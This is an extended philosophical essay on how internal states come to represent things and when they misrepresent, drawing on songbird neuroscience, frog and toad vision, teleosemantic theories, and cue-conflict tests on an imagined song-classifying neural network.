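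If the raters who rank a model's outputs share a false belief, training strengthens the states that lead the model to repeat it, so the raters' belief, rather than the fact, explains what training kept. This favours the ICML paper. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the facts explain why raters believe most of what they do, so the explanation traces back to the world. But a bird also explains the sound of its song, and a history that contains both doesn't by itself show which of them a state is about.

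The people who labelled the recordings or ranked the answers did not give R its meaning by interpreting it. They judged songs or answers, not activations, and may not have known that R existed. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state came to have its meaning, which may involve people, from whether it has a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's reading. Similarly, a sparrow's tutor helps determine what the young bird's states are about without interpreting them.

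### Training history or present use

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, applies the argument from selection to interpretability, the study of what a network's internal states represent. In their version of Fodor's example, a cow on a dark night activates a network's state for horses. Wentworth says most methods in the field look for correlations, so a researcher might conclude that the state stands for a mixture of things, without considering that the network has made a mistake. To recognise the mistake, researchers would have to examine what training optimised the state to do. Wentworth says this approach addresses the problem, which correlational methods don't, but he doesn't insist that it is the right solution.

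*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes looking at present use instead. A system has a *deployment function* if people design it, deploy it or use it for some purpose, and a component has one if it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows how. Roman concrete, for example, survives in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but according to the abstract, forming the plates was still the minerals' function. A component whose function is to carry information about something misrepresents when it fails to do so. The abstract argues that this account suits researchers better, since they usually want to know why a system fails at what people now use it for.

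That may well be true of researchers' needs. But if another laboratory used the invented network, unchanged, to find recordings with short opening notes, R would come to refer to short notes there while still referring to type A in the laboratory that built it. R's meaning would then depend on what people want from it. Since those wants are about something, the explanation is circular in the same way as one that relies on a constitutive interpreter. Deployment functions are a good account of when a tool is working, but they don't explain whether a category can refer without an interpreter.

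A commenter on the Wentworth–Petersen dialogue also rejects the appeal to optimisation. He argues that people can be wrong about whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet, even though the answer has never affected anyone's evolutionary fitness. He would call the horse state mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what someone will see when they shine a torch on the cow.

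## Looking for errors that the system itself corrects

The commenter in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* who judges the horse state by its predictions can identify errors without appealing to history. He adds that if someone thinks her torch is equally likely to show brown fur or black and white patches, her state may simply mean "horse or cow at night".

To try this on the invented network, the builders must give it something to predict. Suppose A and B songs end differently, the network receives only the opening of each recording, and a further layer uses R to predict the ending. If R responds as before, 90 of the 110 recordings that activate it will end like A, so a well-trained layer gives an A ending a probability of 0.82 when R is active. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, which is 0.29 bits for an A ending and 2.46 bits for a B ending.

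Each of the 20 B recordings is surprising, but the layer assigned such endings an 18% probability and they occurred 18% of the time. By the commenter's criterion, R then seems to mean "A or one of those B songs". If the layer had treated R as a certain sign of A, R would have been wrong 20 times. It is odd for R's meaning to depend on how much probability the next layer assigns to A. A forecaster who gives rain an 82% chance still means rain by "rain". The criterion doesn't distinguish between being unsure whether a song is of type A and having a state that covers both kinds of song. It also leaves out what the system does after a prediction fails, which is the starting point for two more developed theories.

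### Errors that a system can detect

Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, requires that a system be able to detect when its own representations are wrong. Without this, he argues, error couldn't guide what the system does or learns. He thinks theories based on history fail the requirement, because a frog can't compare its present fly-state with the evolutionary history of such states. Fodor's theory fails too. A poison molecule may fit a cell's receptor only because it mimics a natural transmitter, which would fit the receptor even if the poison didn't. This meets Fodor's condition of asymmetric dependence, but the cell has only malfunctioned and isn't mistaken about anything.

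A heart can fail even though it has no access to its evolutionary history. An observer who compares the past with the present finds the failure but doesn't create it. This weakens Bickhard's objection that an error defined by history exists only for such an observer. His argument about learning is stronger, because an error that nothing in the frog responds to can't explain how the frog improves. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, similarly argue that we need misrepresentation to explain how agents learn from mistakes.

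A system can't step outside itself to compare its representations with the world, so it is hard to see how it could detect such errors. Bickhard's solution is for the system to compare the internal state it expected with the one it enters. A frog that is ready to flick its tongue also has an internal pointer to the state it will enter if the flick succeeds. If it flicks and doesn't enter that state, the expectation has failed. Bickhard's *The Interactivist Model* counts this as a failure for the organism itself, because its own processing has access to both the expectation and the outcome.

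This answer changes what the frog represents. On Bickhard's view, the frog represents the possibility of flicking its tongue and eating, not the fly. The state that detects flies only sets up an indication of that possibility and isn't itself a representation. He says the same of trained networks, which detect patterns without representing anything as the source of those patterns. R would therefore have no content. The sparrow's B-state would only prepare an expectation such as "if I sing B now, he will back off", and that expectation could be false without the state referring to a song.

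Bickhard does offer an account of how objects are represented. A child can turn a toy block over, chew it or throw it, and each action leaves the others available. The whole set of possibilities survives putting the block in a toy box, but not burning it. He proposes that representing an object, at its simplest, means keeping track of such a set. A rival that a sparrow can answer, chase and find again the next day might qualify as an object in this sense, but it is less clear how a type of song would.

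### Buckner's forward-looking theory

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, agrees that the system has to register its own errors, but defines content by the results of correcting them. A state's content is the property in the environment that the state would most likely come to track better if the system's error-correcting learning revised it.

Buckner's daughter, aged three, called the first tiger she saw a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her category had never matched cats perfectly. Yet it seems wrong to say that she had no category for cats, or that hers covered tigers too. Buckner says her category was about cats because, like most children, she would come to exclude tigers once she learned of the mistake.

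The theory doesn't require anyone to know in advance where learning will end. Suppose an animal sees a plastic decoy and enters its duck state. It has learned to expect quacking and feathers, so when these don't appear, it has evidence of a mistake. It might then give more weight to quacking and less to the features that decoys share with ducks. A bad revision causes more failed predictions later, so the category tends to settle on groupings that exist in the environment.

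Buckner illustrates this with a model of the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. The model is a network that predicts its next inputs from its previous ones. It has fewer internal units than inputs, so it can't memorise every pattern. It has to separate patterns that lead to different outcomes and merge patterns that lead to the same ones.

An experiment that Buckner helped run on ravens may show merging. The birds first learned to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food. Later they hid food while the peephole was open and a loudspeaker played sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when another bird could watch them, although no other bird's gaze was visible. Buckner concludes that their state had been about *seeing* rather than the direction of a visible gaze. Some sceptics remain unconvinced.

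On Buckner's account, a frog that can't learn to stop striking at pellets has no such content. He also excludes learning from an outside label, because whoever supplies the label has already done what a theory of content should explain. The training that produced R therefore doesn't count, but the system's learning from its own failed predictions would.

Suppose the predicting network keeps learning and finds a feature of the openings that separates the 20 B songs from the A songs. If R stops responding to those 20, every song that activates it ends like A, and the average uncertainty about the ending falls from 0.60 bits to 0.24. On Buckner's theory, R would then have been about type A all along, even while the next layer was splitting its prediction between the two endings. If the openings contain no such feature, the network could never learn to exclude those songs. R then couldn't have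 meant "type A", because Buckner won't assign content finer than a system's best future discrimination.

### A test with decoys

Buckner proposes settling disputes about content by giving an animal evidence of its mistake and seeing whether it revises its category. For the song sparrow, an experimenter could synthesise songs that open almost like B, with one note slightly too long, and end like some other type. The opening should activate the B-state, and the ending would reveal the mismatch within a second or two. The opening has to differ slightly from B's, because otherwise the bird could only become less confident about every B song.

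The experimenter would measure whether the bird shows surprise when the ending departs from B, whether he abandons a B reply, and whether the same opening still activates his B-state days later.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No surprise and no change | No sign that the bird registers an error: his state may cover the decoy too, or he may expect nothing about the ending |
| Surprise, but the same reply and the same category | He detects a mismatch without correcting anything |
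| He drops the reply, but the opening still activates the state days later | He corrects the response, not the category |
| The decoy stops activating the state and real B songs still do | He has revised the category towards B, if habituation can't explain it |
| He stops responding to decoys and real B songs alike | Fatigue or loss of interest could explain it |

Habituation is the main rival explanation. Playing real B songs afterwards isn't enough to rule it out, because habituation can be as selective as it was in Nelson and Marler's swamp sparrows. Neural responses can also habituate selectively. Yazaki-Sugiyama (2024), in *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong*, describes recordings from the auditory region NCM in which responses to a tutor's song and to an unfamiliar song habituated at different rates.

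A better control is a second group of birds that hears the same false openings equally often, but with noise covering the endings. These birds can habituate just as much, but they get no evidence of a mistake. If only the birds that heard the endings stop treating the opening as B, habituation to the opening can't be the reason. The experimenter should also record the B-state directly, or test it with a different response. Otherwise a bird that had only learned not to answer these songs might seem to have changed how he sorts them.

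Songbirds in the laboratory change how they respond to a song when its consequences change. Gentner's starlings did this, but Gentner had chosen the rule, and the birds were relearning responses, not categories. Nelson and Marler used wild birds, but nothing in their playbacks could have shown a bird that he had misclassified a note. A playback test of errors about rivals has to add evidence of the mistake, either in the song itself or in what the rival does next.

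### What dopamine neurons register when a finch sings

There is much better evidence that songbirds register errors in their own singing. In Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues' *Dopamine Neurons Encode Performance Error in Singing Birds* (2016), the experimenters distorted how particular syllables sounded to adult zebra finches as they sang. They recorded from midbrain neurons that release dopamine into Area X. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more after an undistorted one. Of the 14 neurons confirmed as projecting to Area X, 13 behaved this way.

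The birds probably did not simply dislike the noise. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that noise of this kind gave birds a preference for a place, although it can also make them change a syllable's pitch. The paper also notes that the error signals in the earlier recordings came from the fewer than 15% of dopamine neurons that project to the vocal motor system.

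Another experiment tested what the signal compares. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017), the researchers distorted one syllable half the time and another a fifth of the time. Suppose the bird scores an undistorted syllable as 1 and a distorted one as 0, and the signal is the score minus the average he has come to expect.

| Syllable | Expected score | Signal when undistorted | Signal when distorted |
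|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted 50% of the time | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Distorted 20% of the time | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

When the syllables were left undistorted, the neurons were more active after the one that the researchers distorted more often, as the calculation predicts. If the bird compared each syllable only with a fixed ideal, both should produce the same signal. So the signal depends partly on what the bird has recently come to expect, and surprise isn't the same as error. The bird sang the undistorted syllable correctly, yet it produced a signal. If the researchers distorted a syllable every time, the same calculation predicts that the expected score would fall to 0 and the signal would disappear, although the syllable would still sound wrong.

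The signal also changes later singing. Kasdin, Duffy and Gadagkar (2025) cite experiments in which researchers activated the dopamine terminals in Area X whenever an adult bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing it higher. In their own study of juveniles learning to sing, dopamine rose after attempts that were closer to the bird's eventual adult song than his recent attempts had been, and fell after attempts that were further from it. This resembles Buckner's theory, since the researchers judged each attempt by where the song was heading. But the young bird's brain had no access to that future song, so the signal must have used some standard already there. A 2025 review, *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, reports that juveniles with depleted dopamine in Area X copy their tutor's song poorly.

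Not all dopamine released around singing signals an error. Xiao and Roberts's 2026 preprint, *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, reports bursts of dopamine at the start of song sequences. Suppressing dopamine signalling at those moments caused the songs of adult birds to gradually deteriorate.

These findings show that a songbird's brain can detect a mismatch in the bird's own singing and use it to revise a learned skill, which makes the decoy test worth running. They don't show that a bird registers an error when he misclassifies a rival's song. The error signal for singing reaches the vocal system through its own channel and may play no part in detecting that kind of error.

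Even for singing, researchers don't know what a finch compares his song with. As Yazaki-Sugiyama explains, it could be a memory of the tutor or a motor pattern for his own song. Brothers copy different parts of their father's song, and learning stops at about the same age however close the copy is. So when a finch's song differs from his tutor's, we can't assume he has got it wrong by his own standard.

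### A network that has stopped learning

Builders often fix a network's connection strengths once training ends. R then activates for the same 20 B recordings every time, and the network does not change as a result, so it resembles Buckner's frog.

Suppose the builders copy the predicting network, freeze one copy and let the other keep learning. At first, R has the same causes and effects in both. The learning copy may eventually stop activating R for the 20 B songs, which would be evidence that R was about type A. The frozen copy can never provide that evidence, but that doesn't show that its R refers to nothing.

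One could argue from Buckner's definition that R keeps its content in the frozen copy, because the definition concerns what learning would do *if* it revised the state, and the builders could turn learning back on. But they could attach many different learning procedures to the same frozen network, these might revise R in different directions, and nothing in the network determines which procedure is the relevant one.

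A more persuasive comparison is a woman with severe damage to the hippocampus, who may form almost no new memories but still recognises dogs and may sometimes mistake a fox for one. Few people would say that her word "dog" stopped referring to dogs when she was injured. This suggests that freezing a system removes one kind of evidence for reference but not reference itself. If so, what she refers to can't depend only on the revisions she can still make.

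She can still look again and correct herself. Similarly, a language model with fixed connections can withdraw an answer when later text in the same conversation contradicts it. That might count as detecting an error, even though it doesn't change the model lastingly. A plain classifier that processes one recording at a time can't do this.

### Whether the correction already needs content

To detect an error, a system has to compare what it expected with what it got. The expectation and the result may both already need to represent something, which would make error detection a circular test for reference. Bickhard avoids this circularity by making the expected outcome an internal state, which the system can reach or fail to reach without representing anything further.

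Buckner accepts that the comparison uses content, but of a simpler kind. The duck state is tested against features such as quacking, and the states for those features get their content from evolution or basic conditioning. This avoids the circle, but the simpler content still depends on history. The songbird's correction also seems to rely on an existing representation. *Correctness is its own reward* argues that a learner without outside rewards has to build its own reward function, which the paper describes as a representation of high-quality performance. The error signal can then explain how the song improves, but not why the stored standard is about the tutor's song.

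Detecting and correcting errors may not be enough for representation. An engineer could build a thermostat that checks whether the room warms up after the heating comes on and adjusts its own setting if it doesn't. Anyone who agrees with Ramsey that a simple thermostat doesn't represent temperature will probably say the same of this one.

The demand may also be too strong. *Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues that it is unjustified and that it excludes representations proposed to explain visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. Her visual system seems to misrepresent the lengths, and measuring them doesn't correct the error. Buckner could reply that his theory assigns content to whole agents, and that she does correct her belief about the lengths. But the sparrow's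 B-state may have more in common with the visual state than with the belief.

### Settling on the wrong category

Learning might also settle on the wrong thing. Buckner allows that any single revision can be a mistake, because it can make later predictions worse. He also allows that an unlikely series of revisions could change what a state is about, and that one category could split into two. But on his theory, the stable end point of the most likely revisions can't be wrong, because that end point defines the content.

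Haugeland's birds avoid harmless striped butterflies. A bird that never attacks one never finds out that it is edible, so the bird's caution prevents the correction. If content depends on the revisions that are likely in the bird's actual environment, the bird's state applies to the striped butterflies too. If content depends on what the bird would learn after being made to taste one, the state could still mean "poisonous". Buckner's formal definition fits the first reading, but his remarks about people and frogs, which appeal to what they could learn if repeatedly shown their mistakes, fit the second. An experimenter who forces the consequences on the animal is in effect using the second reading.

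Content would also depend on where a system goes next. Suppose two laboratories receive identical copies of a network that learns by prediction, and in one laboratory's recordings every song with a short opening note ends the same way. Learning may lead R to track short notes there and type A in the other laboratory. In almost the reverse of the Swampman problem, Buckner's theory could give the two copies different contents even though they have the same history and connections on the day they arrive.

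Some decoys go undetected. If a hidden loudspeaker reproduces a B song perfectly and nothing that happens afterward reveals the decoy, the sparrow has no failed expectation to learn from, however many times he hears the song.

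## Separating the thing from the signs of it

A perfect recording of song B gives a sparrow every sign of a rival singing B, though no rival is there. The thing and its signs usually occur together, so a state that tracks the signs looks the same as a state that tracks the thing. An experimenter can find out which one the state tracks by presenting one without the other. It is harder to say whether she can also learn from this what the state refers to, and philosophers have argued about that for decades using the example of a frog.

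### A fly, a meal or a small dark moving thing

A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its field of view. Most of them are insects, so the frog gets fed. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described certain cells in the frog's visual system as bug detectors and remarked that any small moving object easily fools the animal. But the frog is fooled only if the cells' activity is about bugs. If it is about small dark moving things, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made no mistake.

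Biologists know most about the corresponding cells in toads, which catch prey in much the same way. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) describes the circuit. Three kinds of cell carry signals from the toad's retina. The first and second kinds excite a group of midbrain cells, which excite another group called T5.2. The second and third kinds excite cells elsewhere that inhibit T5.2. The balance of excitation and inhibition makes T5.2 cells fire for long, thin objects that move lengthwise, as worms do, and this firing sets off prey-catching. So for the toad, the question is what the firing of T5.2 cells refers to.

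Ruth Millikan argues that the frog's state represents food. On her theory, a state's content depends on what its consumer needed in order to succeed, and the consumer here is the mechanism that catches prey. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her reasoning, that mechanism survived because it fed ancestral frogs, and it fed them only when the state coincided with something nutritious. Light, retinal images and the smallness or darkness of a fly did not nourish the frogs. The state therefore means "frog food here", and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet.

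Karen Neander starts from the input instead. She holds that a sensory state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. If an experimenter replaces a fly with a pellet that looks and moves the same, the frog's visual system responds the same way, so it isn't sensitive to nutrition. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had, but it did favour sensitivity to a certain combination of size, shade and movement. On Neander's view, the state therefore means "something small, dark and moving". The sensitivity spread because such things were usually nutritious, but nutrition isn't part of what the state represents.

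The frog's visual system also responds to the light that an object reflects, so Neander needs a way to exclude the light. She adds that if selection favoured responding to a nearer cause as a means of responding to a more distant one, and not the reverse, the state represents the distant cause. Responding to light was a means of responding to moving objects, so on her account the state represents the objects. Her account also leaves some room for error, because frogs with certain brain injuries try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

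In *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, Withrington argues for a third answer, that the frog represents prey animals. Like Millikan, he requires that the represented thing explain the benefit, but he also requires that it be among the causes that normally produce the state. A moving insect meets both requirements. Nutritional value fails the second, since it doesn't cause the frog to see anything.

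| What the frog snaps at | "Small, dark, moving" (Neander) | "Frog food" (Millikan) | "Prey animal" (Withrington) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A pellet that moves past | Correct | Error | Error |
| A scrap of meat on a thread | Correct | Correct | Error |
| A hand, after brain damage | Error | Error | Error |

The three answers give the same account of when the frog snaps but differ about when it is wrong. Neander and Millikan agree about the frog's evolutionary history, its inability to detect nutrition by sight, and the fact that it will snap at the pellet. No observation of its behaviour could therefore decide between them.

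Even an experiment on evolution would show only what each theory implies, not which theory is right. Suppose breeders kept frogs for thousands of generations in a place where snapping at small dark things brought no food but killed a parasite. On Millikan's theory, the state would come to mean "parasite", whereas on Neander's it would still mean "small, dark and moving".

### Asking which content explains the behaviour

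In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), Peter Schulte proposes a different kind of test, which is whether the contents a theory assigns fit the best scientific explanations of what the animal does. He argues that Millikan's theory fails because the content it assigns includes being food, which the explanations don't need, and leaves out being small, dark and moving, which they do need.

Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, agrees that the toad research decides the matter in Neander's favour, at least among philosophers who base content on function. Prey that doesn't look like a moving worm won't activate T5.2 cells, so "prey" describes their responses only loosely. The cells also respond to the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which toads try to catch but, Collier reports, find distasteful.

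Withrington applies Schulte's test and gets a different result. Jörg-Peter Ewert and David Ingle, the biologists Neander and Schulte cite, describe what they study as prey recognition. Ewert writes of a toad taking an artificial object "as a prey animal". On Withrington's reading, the toad recognises prey. It does so by a worm-like shape, and the ability evolved because it provided nutrition. Collier accepts both "worm-like" and "prey" as contents. The first explains how the circuit processes the image, and the second explains why catching is an appropriate response.

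The biologists' vocabulary isn't strong evidence here, since Ewert might write "recognized as prey" only because the toad goes on to catch the thing. Egan goes further and concludes that knowing what activates the cells and what they then do is enough to explain the toad's ability, and that any talk of content is a convenient summary. Her view is hard to rebut in the toad's case, because the causal account already predicts that the toad will try to catch the red earthworm. It may also explain why the content Neander proposes looks the safest, as it adds the least to the causal account.

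Withrington also objects that Millikan's theory can't keep contents as simple as "food". Millikan excludes extra conditions, such as the absence of a hawk, because, she says, the animal receives no signs of them. Withrington tests this reply on Neander's example of a male hoverfly, whose detector for females helped only when the female was fertile. On the occasions that mattered for selection, he says, the detector's state did correlate with fertility. If sensitivity to a condition requires only correlation with it, Millikan's reply doesn't exclude "fertile female".

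### A hum in the recordings

The invented network can have the same problem. Suppose its builders discover that all the A recordings, in training and in testing, came from one site with a background hum, and that none of the B recordings has the hum. R could then be responding to the song, the hum or both.

The training history was supposed to help with such questions, because the 90 activations that strengthened R's connection to "A" differed from the 20 that weakened it. But the 90 recordings now contain both type A songs and the hum, so they differ from the other 20 in two ways.

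The builders can separate the two with a *cue-conflict* experiment, which breaks a correlation that held during learning. They take 100 new B recordings and add the hum to each. If R responds only to the song, it should still be active for about 20 of them. If R responds only to the hum, it should be active for about 90, as it was for the A recordings. It is active for 70.

To compare the two hypotheses, we can ask how probable each makes this result. If every recording activates R with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of 70 activations in 100 is proportional to p⁷⁰(1 − p)³⁰. The "hum" hypothesis sets p at 0.9 and the "song" hypothesis sets it at 0.2, so the logarithm of the ratio is

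70 ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 30 ln(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 105.3 − 62.4 ≈ 43.

The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms. A difference of 43 nats means the result is about four billion billion times more probable if R responds to the hum than if it responds to the song.

The ratio measures only how much better one hypothesis fits than the other, and neither fits well. "Song" predicts 20 activations, give or take 4, and "hum" predicts 90, give or take 3. The actual count is more than six standard deviations from the nearer prediction. A hypothesis on which B songs with the hum activate R 70% of the time fits better than "hum" by a further 15 nats. The builders would have chosen that 70% after seeing the result, but the Akaike criterion would deduct only 1 nat for the extra adjustable number.

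R probably responds to both, and the builders can check by filtering the hum out of some A recordings. Suppose 40 of 100 filtered recordings then activate R.

| Recordings that activate R | With the hum | Without the hum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of type A | 90 | 40 |
| 100 of type B | 70 | 20 |

Adding the hum produces 50 more activations with either song, and changing the song from B to A produces 20 more with or without the hum. The builders should also add a different steady noise, equally loud, to another set of B recordings, because R might be responding to any continuous sound rather than to the hum in particular.

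It doesn't follow that R refers mainly to the hum. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash will make a mistake if someone paints spots on a healthy child, but her word "measles" still refers to the disease, not to the spots. Similarly, R could refer to type A songs while the network uses the hum as evidence for them. The hum was excellent evidence in the recordings the network learned from. A cue-conflict experiment measures how much each sign affects the state, but the builders still need a theory to determine from those measurements what the state refers to.

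The theories differ here much as they do over the frog. If we extend Neander's account from evolution to training, R is about whatever the network learned to respond to, which includes the hum. On Millikan's account, R's content depends on what made the output "A" successful. The people who labelled the recordings listened to the songs and would have written "A" with or without the hum, which favours type A as the content. Collier's preferred theory allows both, because a state's content depends only on what it has the function of covarying with, even if there is no causal link. But it isn't clear that training gave R two functions rather than one function and a convenient way of performing it.

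### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Engineers call the hum a *shortcut*, a feature that gives the right answer on the training data but fails elsewhere. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) mentions that a network might distinguish huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. For such a network, a husky photographed on snow is a cue conflict, much like a B song with the hum.

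Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must affect the concept's role in the model's predictions. He means "represents" the way a term in a scientific equation represents mass, so he isn't offering a theory of mental reference. Still, researchers could easily take the conditions as a test for mental reference. Before anyone separates the hum from the song, R meets both conditions for "type A" and for "hum".

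Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, connects shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him. Boge thinks that networks develop stand-ins for concepts, which let them do what a person would do with the concept but fail in circumstances that reveal the difference. He also says a network might instead succeed by using a feature that generalises well but for which people have no concept. A cue-conflict experiment could then mislead, because the experimenter wouldn't have included that feature among the candidates.

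In the best-known cue-conflict experiment on image classifiers, published in 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always went by shape and said "cat", while standard networks of the time mostly classified by texture and labelled it "elephant". Many researchers concluded that these networks were biased towards texture.

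In 2025 Tom Burgert and colleagues challenged that conclusion. They argued that making a network choose between conflicting cues isn't a good way to measure how much it relies on each. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured the effect. They found that such networks relied mainly on local shape, and that newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance considerably.

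The two methods correspond to adding the hum to B songs and removing it from A songs. Both change the count by 50 in the invented network, but their effects can differ. If either the hum or the song alone could activate R, adding the hum to B songs would have a large effect, while removing it from A songs would have almost none. An experimenter who ran only the first test would overestimate how much R depends on the hum, and one who ran only the second would conclude that R doesn't respond to it.

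### Burge's criterion of constancy

We can also tell that a state follows the thing if it stays the same while the signs change. Tyler Burge, who thinks that teleosemantics counts too many states as representations, makes this central to his account of perception. A system has *perceptual constancy* if it can represent a property of a thing as the same while the stimulation of its senses varies. For example, a plate on a table projects an ellipse onto the retina that changes as the viewer moves, but the plate still looks round. Burge thinks such capacities distinguish perceiving a thing from merely registering stimulation.

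Constancy bears on the problem of proximal candidates, which Fred Dretske illustrated with bacteria. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards the mud, where there is little of the oxygen that harms them. Anyone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like an error about oxygen, but it isn't an error if the bacteria's own magnets represent the nearby magnetic field. Evolution favoured following that field just as much as avoiding oxygen, because the bacteria have only one way of finding the mud.

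Giving the bacteria a second sensor, for light, wouldn't be enough, because the state could then be about "this magnetic direction or dim light". Dretske required that the creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so that the state couldn't be about a fixed list of stimuli instead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this seems to imply that innate perceptual systems can't misrepresent, and philosophers disagree about whether it solves the problem. Constancy is a more promising requirement for these systems, because a visual system can have it without learning new cues.

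A system with constancy uses information about the conditions to work out what the thing is like. Someone who sees that a plate is tilted can see that it is round, although it projects an ellipse onto her eye. If an upright object projects the same ellipse, she sees an oval. A recorder with automatic volume control gives the same output for loud and quiet songs, but this isn't constancy, because the recorder only discards the loudness.

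This suggests a stricter test for R than playing A songs at different volumes. The builders could play two recordings in which the notes are equally blurred, one because a clear song has travelled a long way and the other because a bird close to the microphone sang indistinctly. Other features of the sound would have to reveal the distance. If R responded differently to the two songs, and in the right way, it would be using that information. A network that ignored blurring would respond to both the same way.

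### Judging how far away a singer is

Songbirds face this problem whenever a rival sings out of sight. In *Putting Distance Back Into Bird Song With Mirror Neurons* (2012), Morton, who proposed the *ranging hypothesis*, reviews the evidence on how they judge distance. Loudness is a poor guide. It falls by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, but a singer can also sound quieter because he has turned his head or because of the wind. A better guide is degradation, the way echoes and the air blur and distort a song as it travels. Birds can hear details as brief as one or two milliseconds, so they are well equipped to detect this degradation.

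In a typical experiment, researchers record a song after it has travelled through the birds' habitat, then play it back at a controlled volume. Territorial birds often answer a degraded song by singing, but fly towards a clear one and may attack the loudspeaker. So their response depends on degradation even when loudness can't explain the difference. But a degraded song from a nearby loudspeaker is itself a cue conflict, and the bird responds as if it were distant. This response doesn't show whether he has misjudged the distance or correctly detected that the song is degraded.

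Morton goes further and hypothesizes that a bird must compare the song it hears with a clean version in its memory to judge distance accurately. If so, the bird separates what the singer produced from what happened to the sound on the way, which is very close to what Burge requires.

Shy and Morton tested this in 1986 by playing birds their own songs and songs from a population more than 500 kilometres away, from inside and outside their territories. The birds responded more aggressively to familiar songs when the loudspeaker was inside the territory. They were no more aggressive when foreign songs came from inside, and they spent a lot of energy searching for singers that were no threat. Morton and colleagues later played songs to male blue-headed vireos that were sitting on eggs. The males were more likely to leave the nest for local songs than for foreign ones, and they came closer to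 the loudspeaker when they did.

Other researchers disagree about the role of memory. Wiley and Godard found that familiarity made no difference to how well birds judged distance, and Naguib and Wiley concluded that general features of degradation are enough. What a bird remembers is also hard to determine, since some species learn songs they never sing as adults. The vireos might have left their nests more readily because local rivals matter more to them. That wouldn't explain why Shy and Morton's birds failed to distinguish near from far with foreign songs, so their result is better evidence for the hypothesis.

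These studies support some form of constancy in judging distance, but they are weaker evidence about the category state. To match a distant rival, a sparrow has to recognise a degraded B as a B. Morton suggests that degradation makes the neurons for a song fire less, though he notes that nobody had shown this. If he is right, weak firing could come from a distant B or from a nearby song that only roughly resembles B, and some other part of the brain would have to distinguish them. An experimenter could check by recording from the neurons while playing real B songs from several distances and altered ones from close by. If the state has constancy for song type, the neurons should respond alike to the real songs at every distance.

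### Neurons for hearing a song and singing it

The motor programme is still a candidate too. Prather's group had found some evidence for it in 2008, a year before their work on note categories. According to Morton, they recorded in swamp sparrows and Bengalese finches from HVC neurons that project to Area X. Each neuron responded both when the bird heard one particular song from his repertoire and when he sang it. In the sparrows, a similar enough song from another bird could also activate the neuron. Neurons that respond to both perceiving and performing an action are called *mirror neurons*.

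A bird normally hears himself whenever he sings, so neural activity during singing could come from the sound or from the brain's command to produce it. Hamaguchi, Tschida and colleagues separated the two in zebra finches in *Auditory synapses to song premotor neurons are gated off during vocalization* (2014). A computer detected a particular syllable and, on about half the trials, played noise or a recording of one of the bird's own syllables while he sang the next syllable. The bird sang the same song with or without the added sound, but what he heard was different.

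The experimenters recorded voltages inside the neurons, so they could detect incoming signals too weak to make a neuron fire. In 34 neurons of the kind Prather had studied, the altered sound had no consistent effect. Two showed changes of less than a millivolt, about as many as chance would produce in the 38 comparisons. But when the experimenters played the bird his own song while he wasn't singing, seven of eight such neurons responded during the day, and all four that they followed into the night responded then. In two neurons that they recorded for more than three hours, the response to playback at night closely matched the earlier activity during singing.

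So the same neuron seems to follow the motor command while the bird sings and the sound while he listens. For singing, that fits the motor candidate, at least in finches. For listening, the neuron's activity could still be about either the bird's own routine, which a rival's song activates, or the song type, which the bird can hear or sing.

A 2010 study by Prather and colleagues counts against the first option. They recorded from anaesthetised swamp sparrows that they had raised in the laboratory. According to Morton, some HVC neurons responded most strongly to a tutor's song that the bird had sung only rarely and briefly when young, or wasn't known to have memorised at all. If an adult no longer has a routine for singing a song, the response can't be about that routine. The old routine may survive unused, but that would need independent evidence.

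A cue-conflict test could use noise to change how a bird sings. Hamaguchi and colleagues shifted the pitch of a finch's syllable over several days by playing noise whenever he sang it above or below a certain frequency. If the neuron's preferred sound moved with the bird's new version, that would favour the motor candidate. If the neuron continued to prefer the old version, that would favour a song type that doesn't depend on how the bird currently sings it. But the bird would also hear his new version every day, so the experimenters would need a second group of birds that heard the altered syllable equally often without learning to sing it.

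### States that describe and direct at once

The same state may also be both about the rival's song and an instruction to reply. Millikan calls representations that do both jobs pushmi-pullyu representations, and vervet monkeys' alarm calls are one of her examples. A "leopard" call signals that a leopard is nearby and also directs other monkeys to climb a tree. A monkey that hears it doesn't have to infer what to do from the danger.

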